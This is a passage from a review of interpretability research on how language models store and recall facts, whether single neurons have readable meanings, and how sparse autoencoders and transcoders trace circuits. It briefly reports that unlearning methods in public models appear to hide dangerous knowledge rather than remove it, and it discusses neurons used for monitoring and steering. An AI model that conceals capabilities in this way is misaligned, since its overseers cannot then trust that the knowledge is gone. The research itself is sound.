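ROME's success seemed to support causal tracing, since both pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact. In GPT-J, they found almost no such relationship, and edits often succeeded in layers far from the ones tracing identified. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results helped a little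 in predicting success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

An edit can therefore work without touching the place where the model stores the fact. In the two-neuron example, a later layer that adds 10 to Rome's score whenever "France" appears would change the answer as effectively as the edit did, without changing either original neuron. Hochman and colleagues suggest that successful edits interrupt a step required for recall, wherever the fact is stored. This would explain the mismatch, though they didn't test it by making edits.

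### Neurons that give access to one entity

Some recent evidence points to very specific locations. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation, whatever the prompt asks about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that represents a single concept such as one's grandmother.

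To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They rescaled each activation by comparing it with the same neuron's activations on 399 generic prompts. Then they ranked the neurons by a score that, apart from a tiny constant, is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

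where $z$ is the rescaled activation. A neuron whose activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The score thus favours neurons that respond both strongly and steadily.

The researchers did this for 200 popular entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six layers. The top neuron for Barack Obama also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name. The FBI's top neuron was similarly stable across its acronym and full name, and Paris's was similarly stable across several languages.

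To test whether recall depends on these neurons, the researchers multiplied the output of Obama's neuron by −3. A score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same score for Trump stayed nearly unchanged at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. But multiplying by −3 is more drastic than switching a neuron off, because it adds three times the opposite of the neuron's usual output to the residual stream. The drop shows that the neuron can disrupt recall about Obama, but not that recall would fail without it.

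Activating a neuron gave stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then activated a single entity cell. They tested 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's top five next tokens when the question included the name. Activating the matching cell brought the right answer back into the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell and 1.8% for the average vector alone. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

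One neuron can't hold everything the model has learned about Obama, because it always adds the same vector, scaled up or down. It probably signals that the text is about Obama, and other weights supply facts such as his spouse or birthplace. For this reason, Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points. Their results are clearest for famous entities and in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing or activating these neurons had weaker effects in the other six models.

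### Several routes to one fact

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process a name before the model can give one particular attribute. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", researchers first looked for the layer after which the name needs no more processing. They copied Merkel's vector from one layer into all the layers above, so that those layers could not change it, and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". In their example this was layer 9.

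The researchers then tested which of the layers up to that point were necessary. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and used Gates's activations to fill the layers they wanted to skip. The model answered "English" when they sent Merkel's embedding straight to layer 5, but "German" when they sent it to layer 4. From layer 4 they could skip to layer 8. They continued until they found a set of layers, which they call a path, that was enough to produce the answer.

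They also ran the search without requiring the path to finish as early as the model normally does. For most facts, this search found a different path that also worked.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average last layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main path: average length, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
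| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average last layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Alternative path: average length, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could even join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative path and still get the right answer. They call the common view that models store facts in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

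The evidence for redundancy is strong. The greedy search finds at most two paths per fact, so it probably misses others. The claim that paths are non-contiguous fits Qwen much better than Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths are contiguous. It's unclear whether a model normally uses its alternative paths. They could be leftovers from training that work only when someone disturbs the main path.

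Recalling a fact could require several layers even if only one of them stores it. Some layers on a path might only convert Merkel's vector into a form that another layer can use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge these different roles, but their method doesn't separate them, so the results show more clearly that recall is distributed than that storage is.

The results also complicate the account in which enrichment finishes before extraction begins. In one test, the researchers put Merkel's finished vector into all the layers above the end of the main path but used Gates's activations in every earlier layer. Llama failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of facts, and Qwen for 56%. For those facts, later positions must have started reading from the name while the layers were still processing it.

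In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons instead of whole layers, interpreting each neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In a simplified example, one neuron for French cities and another for capitals together produce "Paris". Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable, which weakens the usual inference that distributed facts are impossible to interpret.

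### Facts in the arrangement of vectors

Much of the stored knowledge may instead be in the vectors that MLP layers receive. Ravfogel and colleagues found that training small transformers can give each subject a vector that is roughly the sum of vectors for its attributes, leaving the MLP to select the requested attribute.

Their proof uses a simple version of this arrangement, in which each subject's embedding has one block of numbers for each relation. Suppose Merkel's embedding is (1, 0 | 0, 1), where the first block encodes German, her mother tongue, and the second encodes Hamburg, her birthplace. If the question is about her mother tongue, the MLP can subtract 5 from each number in the birthplace block and set negative numbers to zero. This leaves (1, 0 | 0, 0), the code for German. The same operation works for every subject, so the MLP needs no information about Merkel.

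For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the proof requires embeddings with a number of dimensions proportional to $R \log N$. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions to each embedding. The researchers tested this on networks with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, and the required number of dimensions grew as predicted. When they froze the embeddings at random values, the network had to store the facts in its other weights. With the width of the MLP fixed, the required number of dimensions then grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects. But the sum of vectors doesn't save many weights overall, because every new subject still needs its own embedding.

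The researchers also trained a network on one set of facts, froze its MLP, and wrote an entirely new set of facts into the embeddings. The network then answered many questions about the new facts without further training. If the MLP had memorised the old facts, the network should have failed on the new ones.

When networks that store facts this way answer wrongly, they often give the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation. For example, they might give a person's birthplace when asked where the person works. Such errors made up between 78% and 84% of the wrong answers in networks too small to store all the facts for 16 relations and 4,096 subjects. They were much less common in networks with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy.

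Real models show signs of the same structure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an attribute from the vector at the subject's last token. Each probe applies one matrix and an offset to that vector. On a public set of facts that the models could already recall, probes at the best layer predicted the right first token 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Probes were less accurate on the input embeddings and most accurate around three-quarters of the way through the network, so the layers seem to build up much of the information. But reading an attribute with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it in that form.

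The same theory suggests one reason reasoning helps with chains of facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" With ten relations and three steps, each subject has a thousand possible questions. A network that doesn't write out intermediate answers needs either very large embeddings that hold all those answers in advance or a very wide MLP that can look up each step. If it writes down each intermediate answer, it can use that answer's embedding to find the next one. Ravfogel and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Gekhman and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves recall. The explanation fits chains of facts better than a direct question like the one about the 10th King of Nepal.

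### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible, because they concern different parts of recall. An entity cell could signal that a text is about Obama, and several later layers could then add Obama's attributes to the stream as a sum of vectors. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied could each contribute to that sum. This account is a guess, since no experiment has yet followed one fact through all these steps in the same model.

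The entity cells are harder to reconcile with redundancy. Many of the alternative paths rely on deeper layers than those where entity cells cluster, so suppressing a cell should often leave another way to reach the fact. The multiplication by −3 may partly explain why it doesn't, because it sends a misleading signal to every later layer. Differences between models may also play a part. The cells had their clearest effects in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues didn't test, and weaker effects in versions of the two models they did test. Hochman and colleagues also tried to recover an entity's full name from the vectors along each main path, and succeeded for only 12.9% of the paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The vectors might still contain the entity's identity in a form that their method can't decode.

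The two accounts conflict more directly over what MLP layers store. In the key-value account they store the facts, while in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks they store only a general method for selecting attributes. Large models probably do some of both. "Angela Merkel" takes up more than one token, so no single row of the embedding matrix can contain the sum of Merkel's attributes. The layers have to assemble that sum, which requires information about Merkel in their own weights.

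### "Show me where it knows this"

A knowledge graph stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France as a single triple, (Paris, capital of, France). In a transformer, a researcher could ask for the capital of France and find the layer at which "Paris" becomes readable in the activations. That would show where the fact appears during one computation, but not which weights store it. To find the weights, the researcher could list the neurons whose removal changes the answer most. In the two-neuron example, the list would include both neurons, and someone might reasonably accept "one for French cities and one for capitals" as an explanation. But the list would not be a record of that fact alone, because the same neurons help produce other answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Shone and Dunlap found one neuron that adds "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when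 the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

Showing that a model no longer knows something is harder still. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone from its weights. Even blocking one recall path may leave another open.

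## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

If every neuron in an MLP layer stood for one nameable thing, a researcher could explain an answer by listing the neurons that helped produce it. Early studies of image networks found many neurons that seemed to match recognisable concepts. From about 2020, most researchers came to see these as exceptions and stopped studying neurons one by one. Several studies from 2026 argue that they stopped too soon.

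### Concepts spread over many neurons

The simplest way for a network to represent a concept is to have one neuron for it. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many neurons stands for the concept, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many concepts. Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) gave an early demonstration, using a small network trained on facts about an English family and an Italian one, in triples such as (Colin, has aunt, Jennifer). The network represented each of the 24 people as a pattern over six neurons. After training, none of the six stood for a single person, but several had meanings that a reader could work out. One distinguished the two families, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family.

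A distributed representation can also be unreadable. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a code in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Neuron 1 means nothing by itself, because cats and chairs have nothing relevant in common. The code saves space, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. But when cat and chair are active together, all three neurons fire, just as they do for cat and bread.

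Only a network like Hinton's would be readable one neuron at a time. Researchers disagree largely about how closely today's models resemble it.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known evidence against single neurons having readable meanings came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, described one of its neurons that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. You could not tell from this neuron alone whether a picture showed a cat or a car. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

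*Zoom In* also described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog detectors. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later layers could decode. They called this superposition. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that corresponds to some property, such as the presence of a car, and the superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

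Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. As the LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, they also appear when a network's features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with its neurons. Suppose cat is the direction (1, 1) over two neurons and car is (1, −1). Neuron 1 responds equally to both, but a later layer can recover each feature exactly. A picture with cat at strength 3 and car at strength 1 gives activations of (4, 2). Half the sum of these activations is the strength of cat, 3, and half the difference is the strength of car, 1.

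### More features than neurons

The activations of $n$ neurons are a point in $n$-dimensional space, which can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than $n$ features must use some directions that are not at right angles, so one active feature disturbs the readings of others, an effect called interference.

Two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

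$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Neuron activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
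| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. Two active features each appear at half strength, and three cancel each other out. Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 2, for example, is positive for B and negative for C.

Interference causes more errors the more often features coincide. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.03% of inputs. The network could avoid interference by giving A and B a neuron each and leaving out C, but it would then be wrong on the 1% of inputs that contain C. If each feature is present half the time, both schemes are wrong on half of all inputs. Superposition is therefore the better scheme when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

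Larger layers have far more room. A standard bound for random vectors guarantees that a space with 21,504 dimensions, one for each neuron in an MLP layer of Gemma 4 31B, can hold at least 600,000 directions, with every pair within three degrees of a right angle. Allowing six degrees raises the number above $10^{23}$. If $k$ other features are active at full strength in random directions, the typical error in reading one feature is about

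$$\sqrt{k/n}.$$

With 200 other features active, the error is about a tenth of the signal. With 20,000, it is nearly as large as the signal.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained a tiny network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were sparse enough, the network arranged them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. This shows that training can produce superposition. But the researchers chose the features and how often each one appeared, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how often each appears. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the experiment for general readers.

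If language models use superposition heavily, their neurons are poor units to study. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of features from a large learned dictionary.

### Whether researchers misread the evidence

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the *Zoom In* researchers, rejected both of that paper's examples. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which offers a "working hypothesis", argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

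*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron has a readable meaning, but one more basic than "cat" or "car". This neuron alone still doesn't show whether the network has recognised a cat.

The car-to-dog circuit mattered more to the case for superposition because it seemed to show a network storing a feature for later use. That account requires a later neuron to decode the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata reports that none does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The lack of a second example is only weak evidence, since much of the field had stopped looking at neurons by then.

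A better test is to make the network smaller. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will combine unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata trained updated versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories instead. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while a larger network has neurons for many specific kinds. The updates also raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%, with the same size and training data.

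These results are striking, but they concern image classifiers, and "easily interpretable" is partly a matter of judgment. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an image network from 2012. It compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet might have design problems like those that Cammarata blames for the mess in InceptionV1, but that is a guess.

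Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that already detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its training history shows a sensible connection at each step, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

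This changes the explanation for why different things share a neuron and gives researchers a way to make sense of the mixture, but the neuron's signal is still just as ambiguous. Calling the result "one job" also risks making the claim too easy to satisfy, because a long enough chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Researchers have usually described a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it, but it helps to look at the neuron's output too. Shone and Dunlap found a "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John. But it pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the Gospel of John and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

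To interpret the outputs, the researchers used the J-lens, a 2026 method for finding what a model's activations make it likely to produce. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

The sign of an activation matters too. In the gated MLP layers of many current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w^{\text{up}}).$$

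The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate term therefore mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and the other term determines the sign. If the gate's dot product is 4 and the other is −2, the activation is about −8, and the neuron adds its output vector multiplied by that number. The John neuron promotes "John" only through negative activations like this one. A neuron's positive and negative activations are called its two poles, and they can have different meanings.

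Shone and Dunlap also tested whether each layer uses its own code, so that the same vector would mean different things at different depths. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from different layers by their outputs, without needing a separate translation for each layer.

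A neuron's role can be unclear even when its effect on the output is clear. For example, a neuron that adds "John" to the output may fire for both the Gospel author and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. "Adds John" is an accurate description, but someone monitoring a model for signs of hacking would learn little from seeing this neuron fire.

### How many neurons have one meaning

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one job, though many also have minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. Anthropic researchers gave neurons in a small one-layer model scores out of 14, and the median neuron scored zero because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable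 by the most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much more readable networks have become.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text.

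Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, known as experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped these connections into modes, each a distinct role for the neuron. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose causal effect was much larger than the others'. Some had several, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

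AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each one. The researchers tested the descriptions in three main ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Where the neuron fires strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
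- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these tests, because a vague description wouldn't be enough to predict the right activation at the right token. The comparison with random text is easy to pass, since a description that says "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also responded to Utah, because few random passages mention either state. The written texts show that a description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, but a description could pass even if it covered only one of two unrelated things the neuron responds to.

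The descriptions also work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter because they account for most of a neuron's influence on later layers.

### How many neurons matter at once

To test whether weak activations matter, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero at every token. The model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of the neurons at each token, though the loss on rare facts could rise much more without greatly changing the average over ordinary text.

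A group posting on LessWrong as inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). They measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which have no router.

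| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a person reading one line per second would need more than three days to finish the descriptions of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. Søgaard's argument about long film reviews applies here, because a list of simple reasons can still be too long to grasp.

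inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure makes Goodfire's model look somewhat sparser than it is. The original test left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share it needed down to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. Each expert sees only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons can look specialised because the router has already sorted the text. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't checked this in the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

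A specific behaviour may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Their measure, $m$, is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. They kept a chosen set of neurons, $C$, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

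$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. (Faithfulness here is a measure of a circuit, which is narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation.) If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged and 4.8 with only the chosen neurons intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also averaged the chosen neurons and left the rest intact, which should bring the score near zero if the set includes everything important.

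About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, which makes neurons about as sparse a basis as SAE features for this task. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output's coordinates lack. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence removed the rest of the SAEs' advantage.

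The difference between 200 neurons and 286,000 comes largely from what the two tests measure. inneratom-ai required a model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before with the other neurons set to zero. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two verb forms, and the neurons set to their average values could still supply whatever the test sentences had in common. The small circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "does" to "do", but not why it expects a verb.

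### From a readable neuron to an explained answer

Reactions to Cammarata's essay depend a lot on what people mean by understanding a model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

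Potts's complaint about evidence is somewhat weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published their experiments the following month. Hilton's figure is compatible with the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because the two numbers measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still be unable to deduce how the network will behave. Hilton's organisation has a particularly high standard for understanding, and its researchers could not fully explain even a network with 432 weights.

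Suppose a model correctly answers "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers might make three different claims about it:

- **They can describe a neuron.** For example, one neuron might push the model towards "Texas" when the text mentions a Texan city. This says what the neuron does, but not whether the answer depended on it.
- **They can describe a circuit.** Neurons that respond to Dallas might activate neurons for Texas, which then combine with neurons for capitals to promote "Austin". Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for steps like these and changed the model's output by altering their activations.
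- **They can explain the answer.** They would also have to show how much of the preference for "Austin" over, say, "Houston" came from this circuit, and how much came from other routes, such as a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that explanations in this field should concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes and mechanisms, and make claims that could be shown to be false. A good neuron description can meet most of these conditions, and the tests by Tigges and colleagues could have shown their descriptions to be false. But a description of one neuron covers only one link in the causal chain behind an answer.

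Combinations of neurons are a further difficulty. If "French city" and "capital" together produce "Paris", someone who knows what each neuron means also knows most of what the combination means. But if neurons work more like the code for cat, chair and bread, even an accurate list of what activates each neuron would not show what each pair means. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how much such combinations matter.

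Neurons can be useful without a full explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that directly solve practical problems. The neuron results are fairly good by that standard. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they output, without extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

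testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. The Texas circuit could pass, because the question never mentions Texas and the model might have linked Dallas to Austin directly. Learning that a Colorado neuron fires in a passage about Colorado adds much less. The post asks for tests on texts where the prompt gives less away, such as nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

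## Splitting activations into features and tracing circuits

When single neurons seemed unreadable, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a model's activations as sums of learned features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a method related to SAEs to trace how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

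### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, as a vector $h$. Its encoder turns $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each feature in the dictionary, and most of them are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the standard version,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz.$$

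ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. The dictionary usually has many more features than $h$ has numbers.

Training needs no labels. A program collects activations from a large amount of text, then adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce this loss:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

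The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the strengths, so it favours using few features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every direction must have length one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

The earlier example of three features sharing two neurons shows what this loss rewards. Their directions were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, A + B = (0.5, 0.87), and let $\lambda$ be 0.1.

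| Active in the model | Activations | SAE's description | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | A at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | (1, 0) | A at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | A at 1, B at 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | Fourth feature at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When only A is active, the loss is lower if the SAE gives it a strength slightly below its true value. Researchers call this shrinkage, and newer designs avoid it. A top-k SAE, for example, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

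When A and B are both active, the loss is lower if the SAE reports one combined feature, even though the model in this example has no such feature. Real SAEs have a related problem called absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several. This helps when a vague "bank" feature becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks, but is less useful when the new features only detect particular words.

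### Naming a feature and testing it

After training, a feature has a direction and an index number but no name. To name it, a program collects the passages where the feature is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common.

Researchers then score the description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a test called fuzzing. A judge model reads the description and passages with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the score does not measure what the feature does to the output.

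Researchers test that second part by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations and observing how the output changes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The direction clearly promotes talk about the bridge, but the result is weaker evidence about its everyday role because the researchers had set the feature to ten times its highest normal value.

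Barez and colleagues therefore list three tests. Switching off the bridge feature should make the model worse at talking about the bridge, activating that feature alone should be enough to make the model mention the bridge, and neither change should have much effect on what the model says about other topics. If switching the feature off makes no difference, other features probably carry the same information.

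### From features to a graph

An SAE can show that a "Dallas" feature is active in one layer and a "Texas" feature in a later one, but not how the first led to the second. The MLP layers in between make that step hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The paper uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features. Researchers can then trace the computation through those features instead of through the neurons.

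Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

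JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone.

Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. The team built one for a small 18-layer research model and tested it on words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models' top choices matched only 50% of the time. Each layer's errors feed into the next, so small errors can add up.

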